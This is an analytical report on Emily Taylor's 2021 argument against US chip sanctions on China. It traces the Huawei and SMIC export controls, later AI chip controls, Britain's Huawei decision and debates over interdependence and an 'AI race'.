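# Emily Taylor on AI and US–China technology competition

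## Emily Taylor's work and the chip sanctions she wrote about

Emily Taylor is a lawyer who heads Oxford Information Labs, a British consultancy, and has worked in internet policy for more than twenty years. She specializes in internet governance, the rules and institutions through which governments, companies and engineers run the internet. She has paid particular attention to technical standards, the agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together. From 2000 to 2009 she was director of legal and policy at Nominet, the registry for .uk domain names. According to her profile at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, she is an associate fellow there and edits the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, and her team advises the British government on subjects including its AI and quantum standards strategy. She was also for a time a weekly columnist at World Politics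 Review, an international affairs magazine, and one of her columns there is her fullest known statement on American technology sanctions against China.

The chip sanctions are export controls, which are government rules that forbid or license the sale of certain goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers. Since 2019 Washington has used such rules to keep advanced chips, and the means of making them, from Chinese companies, and it is still adding new ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reported that a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a range of new export control bills in April 2026. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, was already moving through Congress and aimed to stop the illegal diversion of American chips to China. Taylor wrote about a much earlier round of sanctions, and she thought that they had backfired and that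 a middle way with China would serve better. Most of her work in this area concerns chips or internet standards, and AI comes up less often than one might expect.

### Her texts and comments by date

- 8 August 2019, on AI: Jefferson (2019), in *The Promise and Perils of Facial Recognition Technology*, interviewed Taylor for Chatham House about face-recognition software and its spread in China and the West.
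- 2020, on internet standards: with Stacie Hoffmann and Dominique Lazanski, Taylor published *Standardising the splinternet*, on how Chinese technical standards could fragment the internet.
- 23 March 2021, on chips: her column on the chip shortage appeared as World Politics Review's *How COVID, Climate Change and Trump Created a Global Chip Shortage*. Technology Times (2021) reprinted the text, and Oxford Information Labs (2021) posted a notice of it with the date.
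- 23 April 2021, on technology policy: a short notice, Taylor (2021), *Jeremy Fleming's speech on China and Tech*, records that she spoke to the *Financial Times* about Britain's need to move beyond pure containment of China, meaning a policy of holding back a rival's technological rise by denying it inputs. Fleming was then head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.
- 29 April 2021, on chips: she discussed the shortage with the broadcaster Evan Davis, according to Taylor (2021), in *The Microchip Shortage*.
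- 8 June 2021, on internet standards: Taylor (2021), in *China's 'New IP' Tech Standards Could Hardwire Repression Into the Internet*, turned to a Chinese proposal for new basic internet protocols.
- 27 August 2021, on internet standards: Oxford Information Labs posted a draft chapter on New IP and human rights that she wrote with Carolina Caeiro and Kate Jones.
- 2021–22, on internet standards: Pollock and Taylor (2021), in *Understanding China's Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies*, traced China's growing role in the organisations that write standards. They mentioned AI in passing, as one of the subjects before study groups at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.
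- 5 February 2022, on internet standards: she spoke about standards and geopolitics at an online conference on "decoupling", the separation of the Chinese and Western economies.
- 23 December 2022, on chips: Oxford Information Labs (2022) announced a comment by her on the latest American export controls against China.
- 3 July 2023, on AI: Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco (2023), in *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023*, reviewed a British project on AI standards.

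The two AI items have little to do with chips. In the 2019 interview, Taylor described data as what AI developers were short of. "There is a grab for as much data as possible," she told Jefferson, because AI has to be trained on huge datasets before it becomes workable, which gives governments, armed forces and companies a reason to collect data. She saw different social norms in China but also many parallels with the West in how people used the technology. The 2023 evaluation covers the AI Standards Hub, which the British government launched in October 2022 to help companies, researchers and civil society take part in writing international AI standards. The government hired Taylor's firm to review the pilot phase independently, according to its *AI Standards Hub pilot evaluation report*.

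Taylor also belonged to the research network of the Global Commission on Internet Governance, a joint project of Chatham House and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. LexisNexis' *Emily Taylor* lists two papers for the commission, neither of them about AI. They are "ICANN: Bridging the Trust Gap", on the body that coordinates the world's domain names, and "Privatisation of Human Rights".

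### How a chip gets made

In her March 2021 column, Taylor divided the chip industry into three groups of companies. The first designs chips and owns the intellectual property in the designs: Intel, Nvidia and AMD in the United States, and Arm in Britain. The second writes the software needed to get a design into production. A modern chip holds billions of transistors, too many to place by hand, so engineers describe what a circuit should do, and the software turns the description into an exact layout and checks it for errors. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence Design Systems, lead this market. The third group runs the foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Taylor named TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and SMIC of China as the leading foundries.

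Foundries are hard to replace at short notice. Making chips requires tightly controlled toxic gases and extremely clean rooms, because a speck of dust on a transistor acts "like a boulder", in the phrase Taylor quoted. If the power fails, all the chips in production are lost. Samsung's Texas plant stopped during a freeze in mid-February 2021 and had not restarted by 17 March.

Taylor left out a fourth group, the companies that make the machines foundries use. Several of the most important, such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, are American.

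A supply chain this narrow has chokepoints, which are steps controlled by so few suppliers that a state can block them. The US government has authority over Synopsys, Cadence and the American machine makers, which gives it leverage over foreign factories it doesn't own.

AI depends on the most advanced products of this chain. Taylor mentioned AI once in the column, listing it with machine learning and high-end graphics as something high-performance chips can support, without explaining why. Training a large AI model means repeating simple multiplications and additions an enormous number of times, with thousands of chips sharing the work. Smaller transistors let a foundry fit more on each chip and reduce the energy each operation takes. A developer with older chips can use more of them, but they will use more electricity and spend more time passing data to one another. Compute, the processing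 power used to train and run AI models, therefore limits what a developer can build. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, an article on proposals to build restrictions into the chips themselves, ranks this hardware among the most important constraints on AI development and calls the market for it extraordinarily concentrated.

### Huawei and the Taiwanese foundry

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, was the first company to feel the full effect of the chip sanctions. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed chips, and TSMC manufactured the best of them.

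The American campaign began in May 2019, when the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which nobody may send American goods, software or technology without a licence. The list had existed since 1997. Taylor called the measure "disastrous and sweepingly wide" and wrote that it was "hastily suspended" once the harm to American companies became clear. The department did relax it quickly, but only in part, so "suspended" is too strong. Within days of the listing it issued a temporary general licence, at first for 90 days, which let American companies go on supporting existing Huawei networks and handsets. It renewed the licence several times and let it lapse in August 2020. Huawei stayed on the list throughout, and the licence did not cover new products. Google, whose Android system Taylor gave as her example, could keep updating older Huawei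 phones but could not put its apps on new ones.

The 2019 listing also left a gap because it covered goods made abroad mainly when controlled American content exceeded a quarter of their value. Chips that TSMC made in Taiwan to HiSilicon's designs generally fell below that threshold, so TSMC kept supplying Huawei.

Washington closed this gap in two steps. On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department rewrote its foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Whether a chip was covered now depended on how it was made rather than how much of it was American. If Huawei or HiSilicon had designed the chip and the foundry used certain American equipment to make it, the foundry needed a US licence before shipping it to Huawei. The amendment also covered chip designs that HiSilicon had produced with controlled American software.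 TSMC could not run an advanced production line without American machines, and it could not risk losing access to them or to its American customers. It stopped taking new orders from Huawei and used a 120-day grace period to ship what was already in production.

Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed for general sale. On 17 August 2020, the department extended the rule to those chips if their maker had used controlled American software or technology and Huawei was a party to the deal.

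Taylor wrote that the sanctions "leveraged the chokepoint controlled by U.S. software providers" between design and production, and she contrasted this "microtargeted" approach with the blunt listing of 2019. Her account is correct but incomplete. The May rule covered the chips that TSMC was making for Huawei because TSMC used American manufacturing equipment. To get round it, Huawei would have needed a foundry without American machines as well as a Chinese substitute for Synopsys.

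SMIC, the obvious Chinese alternative, used American equipment, and its technology was years behind TSMC's. It soon faced sanctions itself. Taylor dated them to September 2020 and quoted the American claim of an "unacceptable risk" that SMIC was supplying the Chinese military. The month and the phrase are correct, but the September measure was a letter telling American suppliers that they needed licences for certain exports to SMIC. The heavier step came on 18 December 2020, when the Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List and said it would by default refuse licences for items needed only to make the most advanced chips, those of the 10-nanometre generation and below. Her column, published three months later, does not mention the December listing.

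None of these measures singled out AI. Controls written with AI computing in mind came in October 2022, under President Biden, and reused the foreign direct product rule that had worked against Huawei. The table of new rules in Rhodium Group's *Freeze in Place Appendix* (2022) includes one such rule for advanced computing and another aimed at 28 organisations involved in supercomputing. More Entity List additions took effect on 16 December 2022, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022). Semafor's *Biden administration will blacklist Chinese chipmaker YMTC, 21 others* described the listings as part of a move to keep supercomputing devices from China. Taylor commented on the "latest wave" a week later, so she probably meant these listings. In December 2024 the administration also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's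 Updated Export Controls* describes as critical for AI. Taylor published her argument about sanctions before the October 2022 controls.

### Why Britain changed its mind about Huawei

Taylor thought the May 2020 rule had a decisive effect in London. Britain had bought mobile equipment from Huawei for 17 years, she wrote, while a Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre checked the equipment's security and quality. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the centre may have let Britain examine Huawei's technology more closely than any other supplier's. Britain's policy was to manage the risk, and in January 2020 the government applied it to 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks. It kept Huawei out of the sensitive core but allowed it what King's College London's *Huawei and 5G* describes as a 35% stake in the provision of 5G.

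Taylor had doubts about where that line fell. EU Reporter cited her view that removing Huawei from the core might not be enough to guarantee security, and that the quality of the software and the cybersecurity around it mattered most. Inspectors could apply this technical test only to equipment they could understand.

The American rule took that condition away. Without TSMC and American design tools, Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips, from other factories, using tools that British inspectors had never seen. Years of experience with the old equipment would be of little help. Taylor argued that even if Huawei built its own design tools and manufacturing processes, Britain would no longer be confident that it could contain the risk. This reasoning didn't depend on new evidence of Chinese spying. In July 2020 the British government banned mobile operators from buying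 new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove what they had by 2027, as Chatham House's *The UK's Huawei Decision* (2020) set out.

Taylor wrote that the sanctions "finally sunk" Huawei's hopes in Britain. The timing fits, and the government gave the same technical reason at the time, but it also had other reasons to act. Washington had warned its closest intelligence partners that it might share less with them if they used Huawei, and senior Conservative MPs had attacked the January compromise. World Politics Review's *With the U.K.'s 5G Ban, Are Huawei's Days in Europe Numbered?* describes increasing pressure on Boris Johnson's government after the May rule. *UK and Huawei*, an article on Britain's competing interests, argues that fear of Chinese economic retaliation kept London from firm action even after Beijing imposed its security law on Hong Kong. That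 would make the American rule look more decisive, but the Hong Kong law came into force only two weeks before the ban, which is very little time to judge whether London was holding back. The technical case was sound in itself, but it also gave ministers a way to do what their allies and many of their own MPs were already demanding, and it is hard to say whether they would have acted on it as quickly without that pressure.

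## Her argument that chip sanctions backfire

Taylor argued against the chip sanctions in a March 2021 column that Technology Times reprinted. She said that threatened companies hoard chips, which leaves fewer for everyone else, and that sanctions cause financial losses for allies and American firms as well as the target. She also argued that sanctions strengthen China's resolve to make its own chips, and that it is "likely to succeed". She concluded that containment would "at best, only delay" China and might speed up its drive for self-sufficiency.

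Her points about hoarding and costs concerned events of 2020 and early 2021, and the dates and sales figures largely settle them. Her forecasts about China had no deadline, and much of the evidence on them now comes from developments in AI.

### Hoarding and the shortage of 2021

Taylor blamed the chip shortage on the pandemic, the Texas freeze and the sanctions. Car sales collapsed when the pandemic began in early 2020, so carmakers cut production and ordered fewer chips. People stuck at home bought laptops, phones and televisions, and chipmakers turned to supplying those. When carmakers wanted more chips again, they had to wait, because a foundry takes time to switch from one product to another. The freeze of February 2021 then stopped several chip factories near Austin. Carmakers were already halting production lines in January for lack of chips, so the freeze can't have started the shortage,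 but it reduced supply further.

Taylor wrote that the sanctions added to demand because Chinese firms that feared losing their suppliers stockpiled chips. Buyers who fear a shortage order more than they need, she argued, as shoppers did with toilet paper. Eric Xu, then one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave a similar explanation in April 2021, though he had an obvious interest in blaming Washington.

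Taylor did not estimate the quantities, and her account does not fully explain how the sanctions affected the supply of car chips. Huawei rushed to get advanced processors from TSMC, while cars mainly use older, cheaper chips from different production lines. The sanctions probably affected cars through SMIC, which does make older chips. Once SMIC faced sanctions, some of its customers moved their orders to foundries that were already full. The sanctions made a bad shortage worse, but the pandemic would have caused one without them, so the column's title gives Trump too much of the blame by listing him alongside COVID.

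Chinese companies hoarded again when the United States extended its controls to AI. High-bandwidth memory is stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. In the month before American limits on it took effect in December 2024, Huawei and others reportedly stockpiled 7 million Samsung units, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the Chinese stockpile would last for the next few years. The AI Frontiers article attributes the memory shortage that other buyers faced in late 2025 largely to the AI industry's own demand. The hoarding weakened the new control more than it hurt anyone else.

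### Who pays

Taylor wrote that sanctions often hurt allies and domestic companies "as much as the target country", but her two examples don't support this. TSMC did lose a very large customer in Huawei, which supplied about 14% of its revenue in 2019, or nearly $5 billion. Other customers wanted the capacity, though, and TSMC's revenue rose from $34.6 billion in 2019 to $45.5 billion in 2020 and $56.8 billion in 2021, its first full year without Huawei. Huawei lost 30% of its sales in 2021, according to the Lowy Institute's *The chips are down for China*.

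Qualcomm, the American designer of phone chips, is an odd example. Taylor cited it because it was believed to be SMIC's second-largest customer, so the sanctions threatened one of its suppliers rather than its sales. Qualcomm's revenue rose from $23.5 billion in the year to September 2020 to $33.6 billion a year later. The company probably gained from the Huawei sanctions, because Huawei designed many of its own phone processors and the rivals that took its customers bought many of theirs from Qualcomm.

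Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fits her argument better. Before the controls, it earned 20–25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025). In April 2025 Washington blocked the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) called cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". A chip designer pays for its next generation of chips with sales of the current one, so it can eventually lose its lead if it loses a market.

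So far, demand elsewhere has more than covered the loss. Nvidia's revenue grew from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025, and McGuire noted that the company could barely keep up with American orders. Taylor's argument would be stronger if demand outside China slumped.

The argument also has a longer-term version. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* warns that Huawei already has equipment in networks across much of the world, and that foreign customers may build all-Huawei AI systems if American chips lose most of their advantage. That had not happened by July 2025. The historian Chris Miller, in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), found only one announced deal abroad, for 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted it.

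### The controls on AI chips since 2022

On 7 October 2022 Washington shifted the target of its chip controls from individual companies to Chinese AI as a whole. It barred the sale to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists two further aims: to keep China from making such chips itself, by blocking design tools and chipmaking equipment, and from building its own equipment, by blocking Western components. Taylor's comment in December 2022 might have shown whether she thought her 2021 argument applied to controls aimed at AI, but Oxford Information Labs' *Semiconductors* (2022) does not quote it.

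The first version of the rule covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed down the connection and sold the otherwise similar A800 and H800. Washington closed this loophole in October 2023.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and capped how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Trump scrapped it that May. Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised his administration to keep some form of country tiers. Direct sales to China were still under separate, tighter restrictions, but the repeal removed caps that would have made it harder to route chips through third countries.

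US policy on direct sales has changed repeatedly. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that Washington would reverse its April ban on the H20, as Feingold (2025) reported for the World Economic Forum. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration said it would also allow sales of the H200, which by McGuire's figures has over six times the H20's processing power. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

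Beijing then delayed imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in July 2026 as negligible. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, without saying why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

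### China's resolve and its chances

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the sanctions. FDD (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours export controls, dates the drive to 2014. A chapter from the Hoover Institution cites a 2017 estimate that China had earmarked $160 billion in subsidies, and a December 2022 report of about $150 billion more. Taylor's word "redoubled" is consistent with this early start. The second package came two months after the AI controls, but Beijing might well have renewed its subsidies without them.

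Chinese companies changed more than their government did. Before 2019 a Chinese chip designer had little reason to use SMIC for something that TSMC made better, but the sanctions gave it one. Chinese customers provided about 60% of SMIC's revenue in 2019 and 90.8% in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. Ma was writing in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that is keen to credit American pressure with China's successes. Zhang (2026) also credited American pressure in the same paper a few days later, in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. One of the companies Zhang described, the memory maker CXMT, had increased its revenue more than sevenfold in a year, but its president attributed this to new capacity, better production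 and high prices in a global shortage.

The H200s in Hong Kong are better evidence for Taylor's argument. Chinese companies want those chips, but their government is keeping most of them out to reduce its dependence on American technology. McGuire saw China's earlier refusal of the H20 as "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get a more powerful chip. Washington then offered the much more powerful H200, and Beijing restricted that too. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwell, but its wish for self-sufficiency looks sincere.

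Taylor's forecast that China is "likely to succeed" has held up well for ordinary chips. China made 484 billion chips in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015, according to Wang (2026), *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*, in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, found that Chinese foundries could fill their factories and make money on older chip types. Hsiao thinks a gap remains in the most advanced chips and in the equipment for printing and measuring them.

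Printing is the hardest part. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength draws very fine lines in one pass. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes these machines, which cost more than $100 million each. The Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked a sale to SMIC that Miller thinks would otherwise have gone through in 2019. SMIC has to draw its finest layers in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Taylor's column leaves out this chokepoint, the one that has held up best, and that omission may partly explain her confidence in China's success.

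It is too early to judge her argument on AI chips. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that China's most immediate problem in replacing Nvidia is SMIC's limited output of 7-nanometre-class chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100. Analysts expect Chinese companies to supply 90% of the home market for AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. With Nvidia largely shut out, they could reach that share without meeting demand. Li (2026) reported in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* a forecast that China will be 66% self-sufficient in advanced chips by 2035, which would leave it dependent on foreign suppliers for about a third of them fourteen years after Taylor's column.

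### Slower factories and competitive models

The best case against Taylor starts with the limited number and power of the AI chips that Chinese factories can make. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei would produce 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Miller wrote that China had legally imported around a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips the year before. McGuire estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips as the highest public estimates, it would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027.

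Part of McGuire's forecast is already out of date. He expected Huawei to have no chip better than Nvidia's H200 until its Ascend 960 series appeared in late 2027. Huawei now says the first of that series will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, *Global Times*). An earlier release should narrow the performance gap in 2027, but it does little to increase SMIC's capacity. McGuire expected Nvidia to make about 10 million AI chips that year and Huawei to make at most 4 million.

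China also has far more compute than its factories could provide. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that it would have 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. Most of China's chips must be foreign-made, including both legal and illegal imports. By Miller's count, a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC until 2024, more than China's own factories supplied to Huawei.

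Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides them with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American prosecutors are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that on 16 November 2026 Washington ordered overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their users. The same rule requires extra licences for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, so it restores part of what the Diffusion Rule was meant to do.

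The controls have held back Chinese AI models less than Chinese chips. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek surprised the industry with R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at a much lower price. R1 is weak evidence about what a well-drafted rule would do, although many people took it as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 H800s, chips that a gap in the 2022 rule had let through, and had rearranged the work so that their slower connections mattered less. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concluded that DeepSeek's success partly reflected Washington's early failures in carrying out the controls, and that the controls could still work if Washington stopped large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative.

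DeepSeek says it is short of chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money, and a technical paper in December 2025 repeated the complaint. After releasing R1, the company had to restrict access, presumably because it couldn't meet demand. Miller concluded that the shortage had hardly affected the quality of Chinese models but may have limited how widely companies could offer them. He also cited reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused, many of them in badly run data centres, so poor management explains part of the shortage.

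In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. They are some months behind the leading American models, while China is years behind in making AI chips. At least one Chinese model now runs entirely on Chinese chips, although its developer reportedly trained it on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*.

### What a delay is worth

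Taylor thought containment could at most delay China, and so far that looks right. She saw delay as little gain for the effort, while supporters of the controls see it as the goal. FDD argues that slowing China gives the United States time to expand allied supply, tighten enforcement and put its own AI to use first.

By McGuire's figures, three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, so withholding them might set it back two to three years. The compute used to train a leading model has been growing 4.2-fold a year, or nearly 18-fold over two years.

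The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* points out that the value of that time depends on when the most consequential AI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, a delay of that length could cover the period that matters most. If it takes a decade or more, China may have its own advanced chips by then, and the United States will have given up sales and goodwill for a temporary lead. AI has moved so fast since 2021 that the case for buying time is much stronger now than when Taylor wrote, although the delay in chips has not produced a similar delay in models.

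Her other suggestion, that containment might accelerate self-sufficiency, is harder to test, and she was right to say only "may", because nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed with ASML's machines. Miller believes that with them SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. China would then have made far more of these chips, but on Dutch equipment. Without the machines, it makes fewer and has had to develop its own suppliers. So the controls may have slowed China's chipmaking and hastened its independence at the same time.

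### Chatham House's alternative

Chatham House took up a similar question in an April 2026 comment on AI export controls, though nothing suggests that Taylor wrote it. Like Taylor, Chatham House doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint, but for different reasons. Taylor expected China to learn to make the chips. Chatham House thinks chips alone matter less than they did, because developers can improve their models with better algorithms and countries also gain by spreading smaller, cheaper models through their economies. It adds that smugglers get chips past the controls.

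The point about algorithms is weaker than it looks, because better methods also help developers with more chips, who can use them on a larger scale. DeepSeek's efficiency gains reduced the effects of its chip shortage, but the company was still complaining about the shortage almost a year after R1's release.

Taylor wanted less containment and a middle way with China, whereas Chatham House would keep the export controls and add compute thresholds that limit who can train powerful models, restrictions on who may run them and at what scale, and identity checks on customers who use frontier systems through the cloud. A rival would find it much harder to get round all of these controls at once, provided that allied governments applied them together. Washington's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres is a step towards the cloud checks. Restrictions on running models would work for models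 that a company keeps on its own servers, but would do little about DeepSeek's, which anyone can download.

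## Zero-sum rivalry and cooperation on AI rules

Taylor also objected to sanctions because she thought they weakened a restraint on war. In her World Politics Review column she called the economic entanglement of global supply chains "a key driver of peace". She argued that when countries depend on one another's goods and markets, they have a reason to hold back in a quarrel, because a break in trade would hurt them. In her view, sanctions that push China to make its own chips weaken that reason by making it more self-sufficient. She made this argument in two sentences, without examples, and didn't apply it to AI.

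### Taiwan's foundries

Taiwan is the obvious place to test the argument, though Taylor mentioned it only as the home of TSMC, which makes around nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. CSIS's *Chip Shortages in the Light of Geopolitics and Climate Change* notes that China claims the island and is willing to take it by force if necessary. Some people call the foundries Taiwan's "silicon shield". The foundries need steady power, imported chemicals and help from foreign toolmakers, so an invasion would probably stop production even if they were undamaged, and China would lose chips along with everyone else.

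Nobody can say how much the shield has deterred China. China has not invaded since TSMC opened in 1987, but it didn't invade in the four decades before that either, when Taiwan had no advanced chips. The American navy and about 130 kilometres of sea may explain why it didn't invade in either period.

Taylor feared that trade would stop restraining states, and in AI this may already have begun. American rules stop TSMC from making the most powerful AI chips for Chinese companies, while Nvidia depends on TSMC for its best products. A war that closed TSMC's foundries in Taiwan would cut off most of America's supply of new AI chips, while SMIC could go on making Huawei's. Columbia Political Review's *The Erosion of the Silicon Shield* (2021) argues that changes in international chip production threaten Taiwan's security. The United States has caused some of those changes. TSMC began producing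 advanced chips in volume in Arizona in late 2024, and the more of them America can make at home, the less it needs to defend Taiwan. Taylor considered only how trade restrains states, not how it also gives them a reason to protect one another.

Still, chips are a small part of what China would lose. It traded about $6 trillion of goods in 2024, and an invasion would endanger much of that trade whether or not SMIC had caught up with TSMC. Most of the deterrent to invasion would therefore remain even if self-sufficiency in chips removed some of it.

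Trade doesn't always prevent war, either. Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's imported gas in 2021 and invaded Ukraine the next year, perhaps counting on Europe's dependence to soften the response. The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade preserves peace only while governments expect it to continue. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States and attacked Pearl Harbor four months after Washington cut off the supply. If Copeland is right, China is most dangerous while it still needs foreign chips and expects to lose them, and less dangerous once it can make its own. That would support Taylor's case against sanctions but not her worry about Chinese self-sufficiency.

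### Interdependence as a weapon

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman made a more basic objection in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can use it to monitor what passes through or to cut off a rival. Their main example was SWIFT, the Belgian messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. The United States used SWIFT data to track terrorist financing, and American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012. Kristeri (2023) applied the same idea to the chip supply chain in *Leveraging interdependence for economic statecraft*.

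Taylor's account of Huawei supports their argument better than hers. She described how Washington used American design software as a chokepoint, which was possible only because the supply chain was so entangled. The dependence was also lopsided, since TSMC soon found other customers but Huawei couldn't find an equivalent supplier. Dependence like this restrains the weaker side but tempts the stronger side to use its leverage, so the weaker side has good reason to escape even before that happens.

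In the autumn of 2025 the United States and China could each hurt the other by restricting exports. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and industrial machines. In October it announced licensing rules that covered foreign-made goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the American rule covered foreign-made chips. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. At the end of the month Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and each government agreed to suspend its newest controls for a year. The agreement is good evidence for Taylor's claim that mutual dependence restrains states, provided that each side can hurt the other, though this restraint is less peaceful than the kind she seems to have had in mind.

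### Three claims in the phrase "AI race"

Taylor has made no known explicit statement about an "AI race". In her 2021 column, she criticized the first Trump administration's "capricious, zero-sum policies" on trade. People who talk about an AI race usually assume that there is one finish line, that the winner keeps a lasting advantage, and that a rival's gain is one's own loss. Her criticism addresses only the third assumption, so someone could agree with her about trade and still think the United States must build the most powerful AI first.

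In July 2025, the White House argued in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compared the contest to the space race, and wanted to build data centres faster, remove regulations, sell American AI to allies and enforce chip controls more strictly. Much of this argument is about market share. If most countries build on American chips and models, American companies earn more and their specifications become the default, whether or not the race has a finish line.

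In *The Myth of the AI Race*, an essay reposted by QOSHE in 2026, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl objects that the plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. He argues that the US and China aren't on the same path to leadership. This is a fair criticism of the plan's slogans, but it doesn't address the plan's argument about markets.

A more serious argument for a lasting advantage is usually that AI able to do AI research would speed up its own improvement, so a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could close it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how this argument spread in Washington under Biden, after the release of ChatGPT. Some officials came to believe that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, was close and would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it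 first would dominate for good.

A commentator for the Lowy Institute doubts this, because Chinese laboratories are close enough to follow soon after an American breakthrough, and because the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. But that monopoly lasted four years, which might be enough if AI improved itself quickly, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that even a very intelligent system can't break into banks and power grids without the right information. Such a system could presumably gather much of that information itself, though. Whether a lead would last is the hardest of the three questions, and Taylor's work doesn't address it.

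*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews how academic and policy writers justify comparing the US–China rivalry with the Cold War, and finds many ways to challenge the comparison. Trade is the plainest difference between the two rivalries. The Americans and Soviets bought little from each other, whereas Chinese developers train models on American chips and American companies use Chinese open-weight models. An American company that builds on a free Chinese model gains from China's progress, but in military uses of AI, one side's advantage is much closer to the other's loss.

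### The middle way

Taylor preferred the approach in Britain's Integrated Review, a plan for foreign and defence policy after Brexit that the government published a week before her column. She described it as a "middle way" that would minimise security threats while seeking engagement with China and Chinese investment where feasible. The review called China a systemic competitor and the biggest state-based threat to Britain's economic security, but also supported more trade and cooperation on problems such as climate change.

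Taylor wasn't sure the policy would survive the right wing of the Conservative party, and it survived in part. Britain became warier of Chinese investment, which she had called "desperately needed". In November 2022 the government ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell most of its stake in Britain's largest chip factory, at Newport in Wales. But Britain also cooperated with China on the dangers of AI. A year after the Newport order, it invited China to the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, although the former prime minister Liz Truss objected, and China signed the closing declaration.

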